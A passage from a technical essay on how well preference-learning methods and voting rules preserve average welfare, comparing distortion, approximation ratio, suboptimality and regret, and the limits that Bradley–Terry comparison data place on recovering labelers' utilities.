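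Randomized rules can reduce the distortion to order √m. To see why they cannot go lower, suppose there are 100 options and ten of them are each the favorite of 10% of the voters. Any lottery gives at least one of these ten a probability of at most 10%. That option's supporters may value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while all other voters may value every option at 1/100. The option is worth 0.109 on average, but the lottery's expected welfare is at most 0.019, or 17% of that. Craig Boutilier and colleagues proved the general lower bound in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* (2015).

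They also proposed a simple rule that comes close to it. Half the time, the rule picks an option uniformly at random. The other half, it picks with probability proportional to a harmonic score, which gives an option 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. An option in position ℓ cannot be worth more than 1/ℓ to the voter, because the ℓ − 1 options above it are worth at least as much and the total is 1. The best option's average score is therefore at least W*. Each voter hands out H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m points, so the scoring half picks the best option with probability at least W*/H. The uniform half has an expected welfare of exactly 1/m. Together,

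W(π) ≥ ½ · (W*/H) · W* + ½ · (1/m).

Dividing by W* gives

α(π) ≥ W*/(2H) + 1/(2mW*) ≥ 1/√(mH).

The last step holds because the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. If the best option is very good, it has a high score and the rule picks it often; otherwise, a random choice loses less. With ten options, the guarantee is 18%, while no deterministic rule can guarantee more than 5%.

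Since H grows like log m, this bound is slightly worse than order √m. In *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024) found the first rule that achieves order √m, and it also works for unit-range utilities. Their rule uses committees of options chosen so that as many voters as possible rank at least one member highly. Representing large groups protects total welfare because a neglected group may be the only one that cares strongly. Even someone interested only in average welfare therefore has a reason to mix responses.

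### How much the worst case matters

These results favor plurality over Borda and Copeland, the reverse of what most voting theorists would recommend. Plurality ignores all preferences below a voter's first choice, and a minor candidate can change the winner by splitting the vote. Alipour and Goyal (2026) write in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that such counterintuitive findings have limited the influence of distortion on real voting systems. They also show that the order largely reverses if voters rank options with Bradley–Terry noise.

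The guarantees are low partly because they rest on contrived utilities. In the ten-option construction, the winner's supporters are all indifferent, and no one else is. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, 2023) therefore takes the worst case over rankings but an average over utilities. It assumes that all utilities are independent draws from the same distribution, and it assigns each voter's draws to the options in the order of that voter's ranking. With two options, majority rule is best under every such distribution, because supporters of either option gain the same amount on average if their option wins.

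With three options, binomial voting gives 7 points to a voter's first choice, 4 to the second and 1 to the third, which always produces the same winner as Borda. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and their median is ν, the rule achieves at least ν/2 of the highest expected welfare that any rule could achieve. For utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, this guarantee is a quarter.

The approximation ratio can be written as the share of welfare a rule keeps or as the reciprocal of that share, and the choice matters once we take averages. Suppose a rule keeps all the welfare in half the cases and 10% in the other half. The average share is 55%, whose reciprocal is about 1.8, but the average of the reciprocals is 5.5. Gonczarowski and colleagues average the shares, partly because the average reciprocal can be infinite even for well-behaved distributions.

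The loss can be large even on average. *Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) also draws the rankings at random, and divides the expected welfare of the best option by the expected welfare of the winner. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, always electing the same option, whatever the votes, loses at most a factor of 2. But if each utility is 1 with a tiny probability and otherwise 0, every voting rule can lose a factor of order m. In the paper's example, on average one person in the whole electorate values one option, and the rankings barely help to find it. Asking each person for the value of a single option reduces the loss to a constant factor for such all-or-nothing utilities.

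The independence assumption is a more serious problem for learning from diverse labelers. It rules out cases where a minority consistently cares more than the majority, as with the poorer students who need to hear about Pell Grants. An average-case guarantee therefore doesn't protect against the losses that make people worry about majority preferences.

Metric distortion instead restricts utilities by placing voters and options in a space, such as a left–right political spectrum, and treating an option as worse for a voter the farther away it is. The ratio compares the winner's total distance from the voters with the lowest possible total. Suppose half the voters prefer a to b, and let D be the distance between a and b. Each voter who prefers a is at least D/2 from b, so the average distance to b is at least D/4. The other voters are each at most D farther from a than from b, which adds at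 most D/2 to the average. The average distance to a is therefore at most three times the average distance to b.

With any number of options, the best deterministic rule still has a metric distortion of 3, and Copeland's is 5. *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates* (2017) reports that plurality and Borda do much worse, with distortions that grow linearly with the number of options. This ranking of the rules is closer to what voting theorists expect, but Gonczarowski and colleagues find the spatial assumption hard to justify in most settings. A cost ratio of 3 also doesn't mean that a third of the welfare remains, since converting costs to welfare requires a zero point.

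A more direct answer is to calculate the distortion for the rankings people actually submitted. If 90% of voters prefer x to y, the formula 2/s − 1 gives a distortion of 1.22, so majority rule keeps at least 82% of the best welfare instead of 33%. A policy that gives y 16% of the time raises the guarantee slightly, to 85%, because it limits the loss if the minority cares much more.

Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues extend this calculation to many options. They prove that the worst case occurs when each voter values some number of top options equally and the rest at zero. That leaves only m possibilities per voter, and a linear program can find the policy with the best guarantee. Solving the program took less than a minute for 99% of 7,742 sets of real rankings. The experiments measured speed, not distortion, so they don't show how far typical elections are from the worst case.

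The same insight gives exact worst-case figures for small numbers of options. The table covers scoring rules, which give each option points for its position in a ranking. A deterministic rule picks the option with the most points, and a randomized rule picks each option with probability proportional to its points.

| Options | Best deterministic scoring rule found | Best randomized scoring rule | Ceiling for any randomized rule |
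|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 18% | 53% | 54% |
| 4 | 12% | 46% | 48% |
| 5 | 9% | 40% | 43% |

Results about growth rates can mislead when there are only a few options. With five options, the randomized scoring rule with the best growth rate has a distortion of 3.17, while picking in proportion to harmonic scores alone has a lower distortion of 2.68.

To use this method on a shortlist of five responses, a developer would need every labeler to rank all five. Labelers usually compare only some of the pairs, and they sometimes pick the response they like less, so their true utilities may not fit the recorded choices.

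## How the difference and the ratio can disagree

Suboptimality and the approximation ratio both compare the welfare of the chosen policy with the welfare of the best one, W*. A short identity links them:

α(π) = 1 − SubOpt(π)/W*.

On a single problem with a positive W*, the two measures rank any two policies the same way, because a smaller loss means a higher ratio. They can disagree when W* varies, for example between prompts or across the utilities that people might have. A loss of 1 gives a ratio of 90% when W* is 10, but a smaller loss of 1/4 gives a ratio of only 50% when W* is 1/2.

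### What each measure ignores

Suppose the best response has an average welfare of 1/2 and the policy always gives a response whose average welfare is 3/8, as in the example of two labelers who each care about a single feature. The table shows the same situation expressed in different numbers.

| Change | Best welfare | Chosen welfare | Suboptimality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
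| Add 1 to every reward | 1.5 | 1.375 | 0.125 | 0.917 |
| Multiply every reward by 10 | 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Sum over the two labelers instead of averaging | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In general, multiplying all rewards by a positive number s and then adding c turns each policy's welfare W into sW + c. The constant cancels when we subtract, so the suboptimality is simply multiplied by s. The ratio becomes

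(sW(π) + c)/(sW* + c),

in which s cancels only if c is zero. Replacing the average with the sum over k labelers has the same effect as setting s = k.

We can make the ratio any number below 1 by choosing c. Subtracting 0.4 from every reward in the example lowers the ratio to −25%.

Suboptimality also depends on a convention, because labelers' choices determine only the product of the rewards and the sharpness β. But the usual convention, β = 1, ties the unit to behavior, since a labeler whose rewards for two options differ by one unit chooses the higher-reward option 73% of the time. Averaging these units across people still requires assuming that they are comparable.

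### Comparisons do not reveal the zero point

Comparison data do not fix a zero point in this way, because they determine the fitted rewards only up to an additive constant, as Gölz and colleagues note. Software has to pick one of the equivalent solutions, and it commonly makes the scores sum to zero, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) does. In the two-response example, the average rewards then become 1/16 and −1/16, and the ratio is −1. If we instead give the worse response a score of zero, the ratio is 0. The same data are therefore consistent with ratios of 0.75, 0.917, 0 and −1.

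Because labelers compare responses to the same prompt, a learner could add a different constant for each labeler on each prompt without changing any predicted choice. In one-step problems, any of these constants can affect α, but none affects suboptimality because the policy has no influence on which prompts arrive.

Linear rewards do not solve the problem. In the earlier example of two actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), the learner can't estimate the weight on the first feature from comparisons. If the weights are w₁ and w₂, both positive, choosing the second action loses w₂, which the learner can estimate. But the ratio is w₁/(w₁ + w₂), which also depends on the unknown w₁. Where the features are centered, the centering determines the zero point. In the simplest case that Kleine Buening and colleagues consider, policies can produce any mean features between −1 and 1. Zero is then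 halfway between the welfare of the best policy and that of the worst, so the ratio can be as low as −1.

Gölz and colleagues require utilities to lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far they can be shifted but doesn't fix the zero point. If everyone prefers one response by 0.2, their utilities could be 0.2 and 0, or 1 and 0.8. Picking the worse response keeps none of the welfare in the first case and 80% in the second, and a guarantee on distortion has to hold in both.

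The economics of welfare comparisons offers a way to state exactly what information each measure needs. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, describes principles for judging welfare as limits on information: a principle excludes a kind of information if the judgment stays the same whenever that information changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists three kinds of comparison that may or may not be meaningful:

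- Level comparisons ask whether one person is better off than another.
- Unit comparisons ask how large one person's gain is relative to another's.
- Zero comparisons ask whether a person's welfare is above or below zero.

Ranking policies by average welfare requires only that everyone's utility be measured in the same unit. The ranking doesn't change if we replace each person's utility u_i with a·u_i + b_i, where a is positive and the same for everyone but b_i can differ from person to person. If one policy loses twice as much welfare as another, that also remains true, but a claim that a policy keeps 75% of the best welfare generally becomes false unless the b_i add up to zero.

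Calculating the ratio α therefore requires a unit common to all labelers and a zero point for the group's average. Each labeler's own zero doesn't have to be right, because raising one labeler's rewards by 1 and lowering another's by 1 leaves the average unchanged. Finding the policy with the highest average welfare requires the common unit but not the zero point, so it takes less information than calculating α.

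### Zeros with a meaning

A defender of the ratio can reply that some zero points are not arbitrary. A blank or useless answer helps nobody, so zero is a natural utility for it. Labelers can help locate this point. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets labelers reject all the candidate responses, treats rejection as an option with its own utility, and subtracts that utility from every response's reward, so that rejection is worth 0. Under Bradley–Terry noise, a labeler who sees only one response then accepts it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 27% of the time if it is worth −1.

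This zero means "just good enough", not "useless". Someone might reject a somewhat helpful medical answer because they expect better. The method also assumes that a labeler's threshold varies with the prompt. If both labelers in the example raised their thresholds by 1/4, the best welfare would fall from 1/2 to 1/4 and the chosen welfare from 3/8 to 1/8. The ratio would drop from 75% to 50%, although the difference would stay at 1/8.

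Setting the utility of useless answers to zero also makes the utility of harmful answers negative, which most results on distortion don't allow.

### When W* is small or negative

If the best policy is worth 0.02 and the chosen one 0.01, the ratio is only 50%, but the loss is just 0.01. The ratio is also hard to estimate when the values are this small. If each value is estimated with an error of up to 0.005, the estimated ratio could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, while the estimated loss is off by at most 0.01. Alipour and Goyal face the same problem when they compare voters' true utilities with the noisy utilities that voters perceive. The noise averages out in a large electorate, so the welfare ratio computed from noisy utilities approaches the true one, provided the denominator stays away from zero.

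Negative welfare is a bigger problem for distortion than for α. If W* is 0.5 and the policy's welfare is −0.1, α is −0.2, which is correctly lower than the α of any policy with positive welfare. The distortion W*/W(π) is −5, which is below the perfect value of 1 and so wrongly ranks the policy above an optimal one. If W* is also negative, α ranks policies in the wrong order too.

Suboptimality can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a serious failure look small. Suppose one response is worth one unit to 4% of users and nothing to the rest, and every other response is worth nothing to anyone. A policy that never gives the first response has a suboptimality of only 0.04, which meets a guarantee of at most 0.05, but its approximation ratio is zero because it achieves none of the possible welfare.

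### Averaging over prompts

Developers care about many prompts, and the ratio can then be an average in two ways. Consider two prompts that are equally common.

| | Welfare on prompt 1 | Welfare on prompt 2 | Average welfare | Ratio of averages | Average of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 10 | 0.1 | 5.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Policy A | 9 | 0.01 | 4.505 | 89% | 50% |
| Policy B | 8 | 0.1 | 4.05 | 80% | 90% |

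The average of ratios favors policy B, which yields one unit less welfare than A on the first prompt and 0.09 more on the second. The approximation ratio defined above is the ratio of averages, and it favors A, as suboptimality does. If the developer can choose the best response to each prompt separately, α is also an average of the prompts' ratios, with each prompt weighted by the highest welfare achievable on it.

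The unweighted average could make sense if rewards on different prompts have no common scale, since larger rewards don't give a prompt more weight. But it requires a meaningful zero for every prompt, whereas α requires one only for the overall average.

Because of this weighting, a policy that keeps at least 40% of the available welfare on every prompt also keeps at least 40% overall. Gölz and colleagues can therefore analyze a single prompt, as long as any limit on the policy applies to each prompt separately.

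### Regret in voting theory

Voting theorists also study the difference, which they call "regret". In *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*, Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues (2017) define a rule's regret on a set of rankings as the largest loss in average welfare it could cause under any utilities that fit those rankings. This is a worst-case suboptimality, not the loss that accumulates during online learning. They divide by the number of voters because the total loss would otherwise grow in proportion to the electorate.

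Each voter's utilities sum to 1, which makes the regret of electing an option w easy to calculate. In the worst case for a rival x, each voter who ranks x above w values x and everything above it equally, and values the rest at zero. If x is in position ℓ, that voter loses 1/ℓ. Voters who prefer w to x add nothing. The average over all voters is the largest possible loss relative to x, and the regret is the maximum of these averages over all rivals.

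Caragiannis and colleagues also derive a formula that connects regret to distortion. If there are m options and a share p of the voters rank the winner first, then

distortion = 1 + m · regret/p.

The winner's average welfare could be as low as p/m if its supporters are indifferent among all the options and nobody else values it. The best other option then has an average welfare of p/m plus the regret, and dividing that by p/m gives the formula.

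The two measures can recommend different winners. Suppose 100 voters rank three options as follows:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | x | y | z |
| 48 | z | y | x |
| 2 | y | x | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |

Electing the compromise option, y, has a regret of 0.48 and a distortion of 37. Electing x or z has a regret of 0.49 and a distortion of about 4.1. A rule that minimizes regret therefore picks y, while a rule that minimizes distortion picks x or z. If every voter has utilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for their first, second and third choices, y is the best option, with an average utility of 0.347 against 0.327 for each of the others. Minimizing distortion rules out y because of the remote possibility that hardly anyone values it at all. A rule that minimizes distortion never elects an option that nobody ranks first, however many voters rank it second.

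The number of options, m, also affects the two worst cases differently. The best deterministic rule has a distortion of order m², but its worst-case regret is 1/2 for any number of options. An even split between two favorites is enough to cause this regret, because the half of the voters who lose may be the ones who care which option wins.

Caragiannis and colleagues compared the rule that minimizes worst-case regret with the rule that minimizes worst-case distortion in simulated elections with eight voters and ten options. The rules elected between one and four winners, and a voter's utility was the value of their favorite winner. The utilities were random, came from people's ratings of jokes, or were random but consistent with real rankings of things such as sushi and T-shirt designs. In every experiment, the regret-minimizing rule did better on average, even when the researchers measured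 the results by distortion. Average regret was usually below 0.1.

The result is about whether the worst-case difference or the worst-case ratio is a better guide to ordinary cases, so it doesn't establish that the difference is the better way to measure a policy. It also comes from elections with very few voters and with utilities that sum to 1, an awkward assumption for language models. But it is a good reason not to choose a learning method only because it has the best guaranteed ratio.

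The voting website RoboVote uses the regret-minimizing rule when it selects several winners. It explains the guarantee to users as an error, such as 0.2, on a scale where the total value that all voters place on all options is 1.

### Guarantees with a factor and an error

Some theorems bound the loss in both ways at once:

W(π) ≥ cW* − ε.

The factor c, between 0 and 1, reflects information missing from the comparisons, while ε reflects errors that shrink with more data. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind in which c depends only on β and is about 0.4 at β = 5. The table shows what this guarantees when c = 0.4, ε = 0.05 and utilities cannot be negative.

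| W* | Guaranteed welfare | Guaranteed ratio | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 34% | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 15% | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 0.10 |

Dividing the mixed guarantee by W* gives a ratio of at least c − ε/W*, which is an empty guarantee when W* is at most ε/c, or 0.125 here. Subtracting the mixed guarantee from W* gives a loss of at most (1 − c)W* + ε. The ratio bound is therefore useful only if we know that W* is not too small, and the loss bound only if we know that W* is not too large. More data can make ε as small as we like but cannot raise c.

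Brodkey and colleagues also prove a bound in which the loss doesn't grow with W*. They measure how far users fall short of what they would get from their own favorite responses. Let R be the average utility that people would get if each received their favorite, minus the welfare W* of the best common policy. Then the loss is at most

(1/c − 1) · R + an error term that shrinks with more data.

Suppose people would get 0.90 on average from their favorites and 0.85 from the best common policy. R is the difference, 0.05, so with c = 0.4 the loss is at most 0.075 plus the error. The mixed guarantee would allow a loss of 0.51 plus its own error. Adding a constant to a person's utilities changes both averages by the same amount, so R doesn't depend on the zero point either.

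This bound helps only if people mostly agree. Suppose half of them value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other half do the reverse. Then R is 1/2 and the bound on the loss is 0.75, which is more than the best common policy's average welfare of 0.5.

### Which best policy to compare with

Both measures depend on which policies we allow as candidates for π*. Suppose two responses are worth 1 and 0 to everyone, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and the KL limit is 0.1. The limit allows the better response a probability of up to about 72%. A learned policy that gives it 60% of the time scores as follows:

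| Comparison | Best welfare | Suboptimality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All policies | 1.00 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Policies within the KL limit | 0.72 | 0.12 | 83% |

The limit accounts for the rest of the loss. The differences add to give the total loss, 0.12 + 0.28 = 0.40, and the ratios multiply to give the overall ratio, 0.83 × 0.72 ≈ 0.60.

Gölz et al. and Brodkey et al. both compare each method with the best policy within the KL limit. This is reasonable if the developer has other reasons for the limit, because the measure then isolates the loss from learning through comparisons. But a tighter limit makes it easier to score well. A limit of zero allows only the reference policy, so every method gets a perfect score even though no user is better off than under that policy.

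Another decision is whether the best policy may treat users differently. Brodkey and colleagues study chatbots that know something about each user, such as their settings or past conversations, but they compare the learned policy with the best fixed distribution over responses. In their example, two equally large groups have opposite tastes. One values the two responses at 1 and 0, and the other at 0 and 1. Every fixed distribution has an average welfare of 1/2, while a policy that gives each group its favorite has an average welfare of 1. That policy's distortion is therefore 1/2, which is below 1, the value meant to be the best possible, and its suboptimality is −1/2.

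A policy that isn't among those used to define W* can beat it without any error in the calculation. A developer should still be careful with such a benchmark, because a coin flip between the two responses gets a perfect score against it, even though adapting to users would double their welfare.

Brodkey and colleagues partly address this by giving each group its own benchmark, the best fixed distribution for that group alone. In the example, this benchmark has a value of 1 for both groups, so the coin flip has a distortion of 2 in each.

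### The share of possible improvement

No useful measure that depends only on W(π) and W* can stay the same under both shifts and rescaling of welfare. Suppose one policy has welfare 3/8 where the best is 1/2, and another has welfare 0.49 where the best is 0.50. Multiplying welfare by 8 and subtracting 3 turns the first pair of values into 0 and 1, and multiplying by 100 and subtracting 49 does the same to the second pair. A measure unchanged by shifts and rescaling would therefore give both policies the same score, and by the same argument it would give that score to every suboptimal policy.

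Ausiello and Paschos (2005), in *Differential approximation*, survey a solution from the theory of algorithms that adds a third value, the worst possible one, as a reference point. One of their motivating examples is a pair of network problems. A vertex cover is a set of points that touches every link, and the remaining points form an independent set, with no links between them. Suppose a network has 100 points and its smallest cover has 50. An algorithm that finds a cover of 90 points is within a factor of 1.8 of the best. But the same answer leaves an independent set of 10 points when 50 are possible, only 20% of the best. If we instead measure how far the algorithm got from the worst answer to the best, the result is 20% for both problems. *On Load Shedding in Complex Event Processing* (2013) similarly distinguishes between a loss as a share of the maximum and a loss as a share of the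 range from minimum to maximum.

For a learned policy, the obvious reference point is the model before alignment:

G(π) = [W(π) − W(π_ref)]/[W* − W(π_ref)].

G is the share of the possible improvement over the reference policy that the learned policy achieves. It equals the approximation ratio with the zero point moved to the reference policy's welfare. Shifting or rescaling welfare does not change G, because an added constant cancels in both differences and a common factor cancels in the division. The convention that scores sum to zero also moves the zero point, to the welfare of a uniformly random response. The ratio was −1 earlier because, under that convention, always choosing the worse of two responses gives a welfare as far below zero as always choosing the better one gives above it.

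The reference point has a large effect on the result. With the same two responses, worth 1/2 and 3/8, a policy that gives the better one 80% of the time has an average welfare of 0.475.

| Reference point | Its welfare | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (the ordinary ratio α) | 0 | 95% |
| The worst response | 0.375 | 80% |
| A coin flip between the two | 0.4375 | 60% |

A lower reference point makes any suboptimal policy look better. The worst response is a particularly fragile reference point, because adding a disastrous response worth −10 to the list would raise the second figure from 80% to 99.8%. Ausiello and Paschos also note that for many problems, finding the worst answer is as hard as finding the best. The reference policy avoids both difficulties, since the developer already has it.

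*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses a related measure. It trains reward models to choose the best of eight responses and scores the choices with two other reward models as judges. It calculates each method's gain over the average score of a randomly chosen response, then reports the difference between its own method's gain and a rival's as a percentage of the rival's gain. The percentages are comparable between judges even if their scales and zero points are quite different, because these cancel. The comparison is with another method rather than the best possible choice, so a large percentage could still leave most of the possible improvement unrealized.

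Measures of improvement are unstable when there is little room to improve. If the reference policy is already nearly optimal, or the KL limit is very tight, G divides one small number by another, so small errors in the estimates can change it greatly.

It is also harder to guarantee a share of the possible improvement. In the example of two voters with opposite rankings of x and y, one cares a lot and the other hardly at all. A coin flip keeps at least two thirds of the best welfare, whichever voter cares more. But if the coin flip was also the reference policy, those two thirds come entirely from the starting point, and its share of the possible improvement is zero. No method that uses only the rankings can guarantee more than zero, because shifting probability toward either option lowers welfare if the other is better.

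## What comparisons reveal about average welfare

Suppose every labeler is honest and there are so many of them that sampling error disappears. Average welfare can still be out of reach if each labeler supplies one comparison and the learner doesn't know who made which. For two responses x and y, such data reveal only the win rate, the share of comparisons that x wins:

p(x ≻ y) = E[σ(β(u(x) − u(y)))].

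A random person's utility for response x is u(x), and the average welfare of always giving x is W(x) = E[u(x)], where the expectation is over the population. The better of two responses x and y is the one with the higher average welfare, so the learner needs the mean utility gap, W(x) − W(y) = E[u(x) − u(y)].

If choice probabilities rose linearly with utility, the win rate would determine the mean gap. Gölz and colleagues cite a voting model of this kind by Caragiannis and Procaccia, in which people vote for an option with probability equal to their utility for it, so an option that gets 30% of the votes has an average utility of 0.3. The logistic curve flattens at both ends, so a person with a very strong preference moves the win rate only a little more than a person with a strong one. Halpern and colleagues explain that any nonlinear curve makes the mean gap impossible to recover in general,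 even with only two responses.

### Two populations with the same win rate

Let all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let β = 5. In the first population below, a minority strongly prefers x, while everyone else slightly prefers y. The second population is the same with x and y swapped.

| | Utility of x | Utility of y |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1: 19.9% of people | 1 | 0 |
| Population 1: 80.1% of people | 0 | 0.1 |
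| **Population 1: average** | 0.199 | 0.080 |
| Population 2: 19.9% of people | 0 | 1 |
| Population 2: 80.1% of people | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Population 2: average** | 0.080 | 0.199 |

In the first population, the minority picks x 99.3% of the time and the majority picks it 37.8% of the time, so x wins about 50% of comparisons (0.199 × 0.993 + 0.801 × 0.378 ≈ 0.50). By symmetry, x also wins about 50% in the second population. A learner therefore cannot tell the two populations apart from these comparisons, yet a policy that always gives x achieves all of the available welfare in one and 40% in the other.

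The problem also arises without ties. Suppose 74% of people prefer x by 0.35 and 26% prefer y by 1. Then x wins 63% of comparisons, although y is slightly better on average (0.260 against 0.259). At β = 5, a win rate can't be much more misleading than this. A response that wins more than 63.3% of comparisons must have the higher average welfare, because no mixture of gaps between −1 and 1 with a mean of zero or less produces such a high win rate.

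If utilities have no cap, a win rate below 100% cannot establish which of two options has the higher average utility. Aouad and colleagues give an example in which 70% of people prefer x by one unit and 30% prefer y by M units. With β = 1, raising M from 4 to 100 lowers x's win rate from 51.7% to 51.2%, while x's average utility minus y's falls from −0.5 to −29.3.

### From win rates to welfare

Win rates still put limits on average welfare if utilities lie between 0 and 1. Gölz and colleagues prove this in what they call the linearization lemma. Write S for σ(β) − 1/2, the amount by which the largest possible preference raises a person's chance of choosing a response above one half. Then for any two responses,

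S·W(x) − (β/4)·W(y) ≤ p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)·W(x) − S·W(y).

The proof starts with one person's utility gap, t = u(x) − u(y). If t is positive, the logistic curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope β/4, so σ(βt) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)t. If t is negative, the curve lies below the straight line joining its points at t = −1 and t = 0, which has slope S, so σ(βt) − 1/2 ≤ S·t. Since S is at most β/4 and utilities are never negative, both bounds are at most (β/4)·u(x) − S·u(y). Averaging over people gives the upper half of the lemma, and exchanging x and y gives the lower half.

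At β = 5, S is 0.493 and β/4 is 1.25. If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the upper half of the lemma gives

W(x) ≥ (0.493/1.25)·W(y) ≈ 0.39·W(y).

A majority winner therefore provides at least 39% of its rival's average welfare. If x wins 70% of its comparisons with y, W(x) is at least 0.16 + 0.39·W(y). The 0.16 comes from the assumption that utilities are never negative, since comparisons alone contain no information about a zero point. Under that assumption, nobody can prefer x to y by more than x is worth to them.

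Both bounds are linear, so they also hold for whole policies, with the win rate averaged over the responses that each policy gives.

### A limit that no method can beat

Gölz and colleagues show that no method can improve on the lemma's 39% guarantee when people supply one comparison each and there are many possible responses. Their proof extends the example above to m responses, including one called a. A share q of the people value a at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value a at 0 and everything else at a small number ε.

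Any two ordinary responses are worth the same to each person, so each wins half of their comparisons. The special response also wins half of its comparisons if the minority's pull toward it balances the majority's pull away:

q·(σ(β) − 1/2) = (1 − q)·(σ(βε) − 1/2).

Choose q to satisfy this equation. The average welfare of a is q, and that of any other response b is (1 − q)ε, so

W(a)/W(b) = q/((1 − q)ε) = (σ(βε) − 1/2)/(ε·(σ(β) − 1/2)).

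As ε shrinks, (σ(βε) − 1/2)/ε approaches β/4, the slope of the curve at zero. The ratio therefore approaches

(β/4)/(σ(β) − 1/2) = (β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

Every win rate is one half, whichever response is special, so the data don't reveal which one it is. Any method must give some response a probability of at most 1/m, and that response may be the special one. The method's average welfare is then at most W(a)/m + W(b), which approaches W(b) as m grows. Hence no method can guarantee a distortion below the formula's value.

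The limit is looser when there are few responses. At β = 5 and ε = 0.01, choosing uniformly at random loses a factor of 1.4 with two responses, 2.2 with ten and 2.5 with a hundred.

Little welfare is at stake in these extreme cases. With ε = 0.01, the special response has an average welfare of 0.025, and a method that misses it loses about 0.015. A larger ε makes the ratio less extreme but the loss bigger. At ε = 0.35, the special response averages 0.42 and the others 0.20, so a method that can't find it loses about 0.21. The table gives the limits for both measures with many responses, and the win rate above which the winner of a comparison is certain to be better on average.

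| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Share of welfare kept | Average loss no method can rule out | Win rate that settles which is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 92% | 0.02 | 50.5% |
| 5 | 2.53 | 39% | 0.21 | 63% |
| 10 | 5.00 | 20% | 0.32 | 74% |

Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6, assuming that people choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. The limit is then 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. Nash learning achieves this limit exactly.

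### Why more reliable choices make the worst case worse

Guarantees get worse as labelers become more consistent (higher β), because a learner who sees only win rates measures how strongly people care by how consistently they choose. At β = 1, a utility gap of 1 raises a person's chance of picking a response by 23 percentage points and a gap of 0.1 raises it by 2.5, so a person with ten times as much at stake has about nine times the influence. At β = 5 the same person has four times the influence, and at β = 10 only 2.2 times. As β grows without limit, everyone's influence becomes equal and win rates turn into majority votes, for which distortion has no bound unless utilities are normalized.

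However, noise makes utility gaps harder to detect. At β = 0.1, the limit on distortion is nearly 1, but a utility gap of 0.5 shared by everybody raises the win rate only from 50% to 51.2%. That shift reaches twice its standard error only after about 6,400 comparisons.

Noise helps reveal the intensity of preferences only if errors become rarer as the utility gap grows, in the same way for everyone. A labeler who clicks at random on every pair reveals nothing about intensity, so this is not a reason to hire careless people. Because choices depend only on β times the gap, a high β can equally mean that the strongest preferences in the population are large compared with ordinary hesitation. A few people with very strong preferences are hard to detect from win rates, however carefully everyone answers.

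### Several answers from the same person

The limit assumes that the learner cannot tell whether any two answers came from the same person. If each person makes two or more comparisons, Gölz and colleagues can prove the limit only for methods that give a probability of at most 1/m to a Condorcet loser, a response that loses to every other one by majority. In their construction, a slight increase in ε turns the special response into a Condorcet loser, although it still has the highest average welfare. They call a rule that would find this response "arguably unnatural", but the rule would be right by the standard of average welfare.

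Linked answers can help because they reveal when a response divides people. Suppose there are several ordinary responses and the special response a, with β = 5 and ε = 0.1, so that 19.9% of people love a. In the mirror-image population, 19.9% value a at 0 and everything else at 1, while the rest value a at 0.1 and everything else at 0. Response a is the best in the first population and the worst in the second. The table shows how often a wins if each person's errors are independent.

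| | A minority loves a | A minority dislikes a | Everyone is indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both of two comparisons by one person | 31% | 31% | 25% |
| All of three comparisons by one person | 24% | 19% | 12.5% |
| One choice of the best of three responses | 38% | 36% | 33% |

Two comparisons per person show that a is divisive, but not whether the people with strong feelings are for or against it. Three comparisons per person show this too, as does a single choice of the best of three responses if people pick each response with probability proportional to e^(βu). According to Halpern and colleagues, recent work finds that best-of-three choices identify essentially everything about a population's utilities under suitable structural conditions.

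The independence of errors matters here. Someone in a bad mood may dislike the tone of a response and reject it three times in a row. A learner that treats those rejections as independent judgments will overestimate the strength of that person's preference.

Another option is to record what type of user made each comparison. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study this option for DPO and other methods that skip the reward model. DPO would find the policy with the best average reward (less the KL penalty) if the average of the logistic curve over people equaled the curve's value at their average reward gap. The leading error in that approximation depends on how much the gap varies between people, and two answers from the same person give some information about that variation. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to correct DPO's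 objective, which improves it but does not make it exact.

Shirali and colleagues construct a training objective that leads to the best policy as data accumulate, provided every user type answers every pair. But the objective uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no exact objective that trains the policy directly can use the rest. If the types chose independently and at random, three types would agree on a quarter of the pairs and ten types on 0.2%. Shirali and colleagues conclude that being both exact and efficient with data requires training separate reward models, which takes extra resources.

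They also prove that, under weak conditions, weighted averages are the only combinations of the types' rewards that rank responses the same way under every set of rewards consistent with the choices. The minimum and Nash welfare do not have this property, because they depend on zero points that the choices do not determine. Knowing labelers' identities is therefore enough to recover the average, but the other objectives require a further assumption.

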